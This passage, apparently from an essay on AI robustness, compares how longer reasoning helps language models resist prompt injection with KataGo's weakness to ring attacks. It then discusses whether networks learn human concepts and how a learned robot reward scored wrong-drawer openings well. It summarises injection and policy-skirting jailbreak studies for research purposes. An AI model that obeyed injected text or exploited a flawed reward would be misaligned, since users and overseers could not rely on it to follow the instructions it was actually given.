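Extra reasoning can greatly help language models resist some attacks, whereas extra search helped KataGo only slowly against rings. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's early reasoning models on tasks such as arithmetic problems, with a section of text that the models had been told to ignore. The attacker filled that section with material meant, for instance, to make the model answer 42. On many tasks with a clear right answer, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, without any training on the attacks.

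Longer reasoning helped only when there was a clear rule. Attackers seeking help with harmful activities often found a wording that did not clearly break the policy, and longer reasoning did not stop them. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split in 12 open models. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of injected instructions with a short reasoning limit and about 75% with a long one. On harmful requests, longer reasoning made little difference.

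A plausible explanation for the contrast with Go is that a language model that reasons can go back to its written instructions and check whether a piece of text falls under them. KataGo's search has no separate definition of a safe group to check against, and it uses the same value network to evaluate every new position except those where the game ends. A reasoning model can still misread its instructions in the same way each time, in which case more reasoning would help about as little as more search helps KataGo.

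*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) suggests a closer parallel. In models that read both images and text, extra reasoning gave little protection against strong attacks on an image when the model had only light training on such attacks. It helped much more when the changes were smaller and the image stayed closer to the training data. If this holds generally, extra reasoning would help least in the most unfamiliar situations, just as search helps KataGo least in the most unfamiliar positions.

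### Whether the networks share the concept of a living group

Rings also come up in a debate about whether AI systems will share human concepts. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, some concepts, such as "tree", describe the world so well that any capable learner will arrive at them. If that is right, developers could expect advanced systems to share many of the concepts people use to say what they want.

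KataGo seems to be a counterexample to the hypothesis. A liberty has an exact definition, but if Wu's explanation is right, the network learned a close substitute that fails on rings of stones. Sceptics of the hypothesis stress how close the two concepts are. If a learner can settle on a slightly wrong concept as easily as on the right one, it has no particular tendency to learn the right one.

Defenders of the hypothesis can answer that the network has learned something very close to the human concept. It correctly predicts which groups will live in a vast number of positions it has never seen, which would be hard to do with an unrelated concept. Large rings were very rare in its training, so the hypothesis could still hold wherever the training data distinguish a concept from similar ones.

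Tseng and colleagues' results make this defence harder to accept. Even after training on many rings, their victim networks did not learn a feature that amateurs pick up easily, so rarity alone cannot explain the failure. The networks may also lack a convenient way to represent a ring.

The comparison with people is not quite fair, because a person who meets an unfamiliar group stops and counts, while the value network has to evaluate the position in one pass. People's first impressions of a large ring might be wrong quite often too, and nobody seems to have tested them under the same conditions.

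A learned objective may fail even when the concept it has learned is nearly right. Robometer's scores tracked whether a robot had made progress with a drawer, which usually matched whether it had done its task. But the scores hardly depended on which drawer it had opened, which anyone giving the instruction would assume mattered. This made little difference to Robometer's overall accuracy, but training on its scores nearly doubled the robot's wrong-drawer failures.
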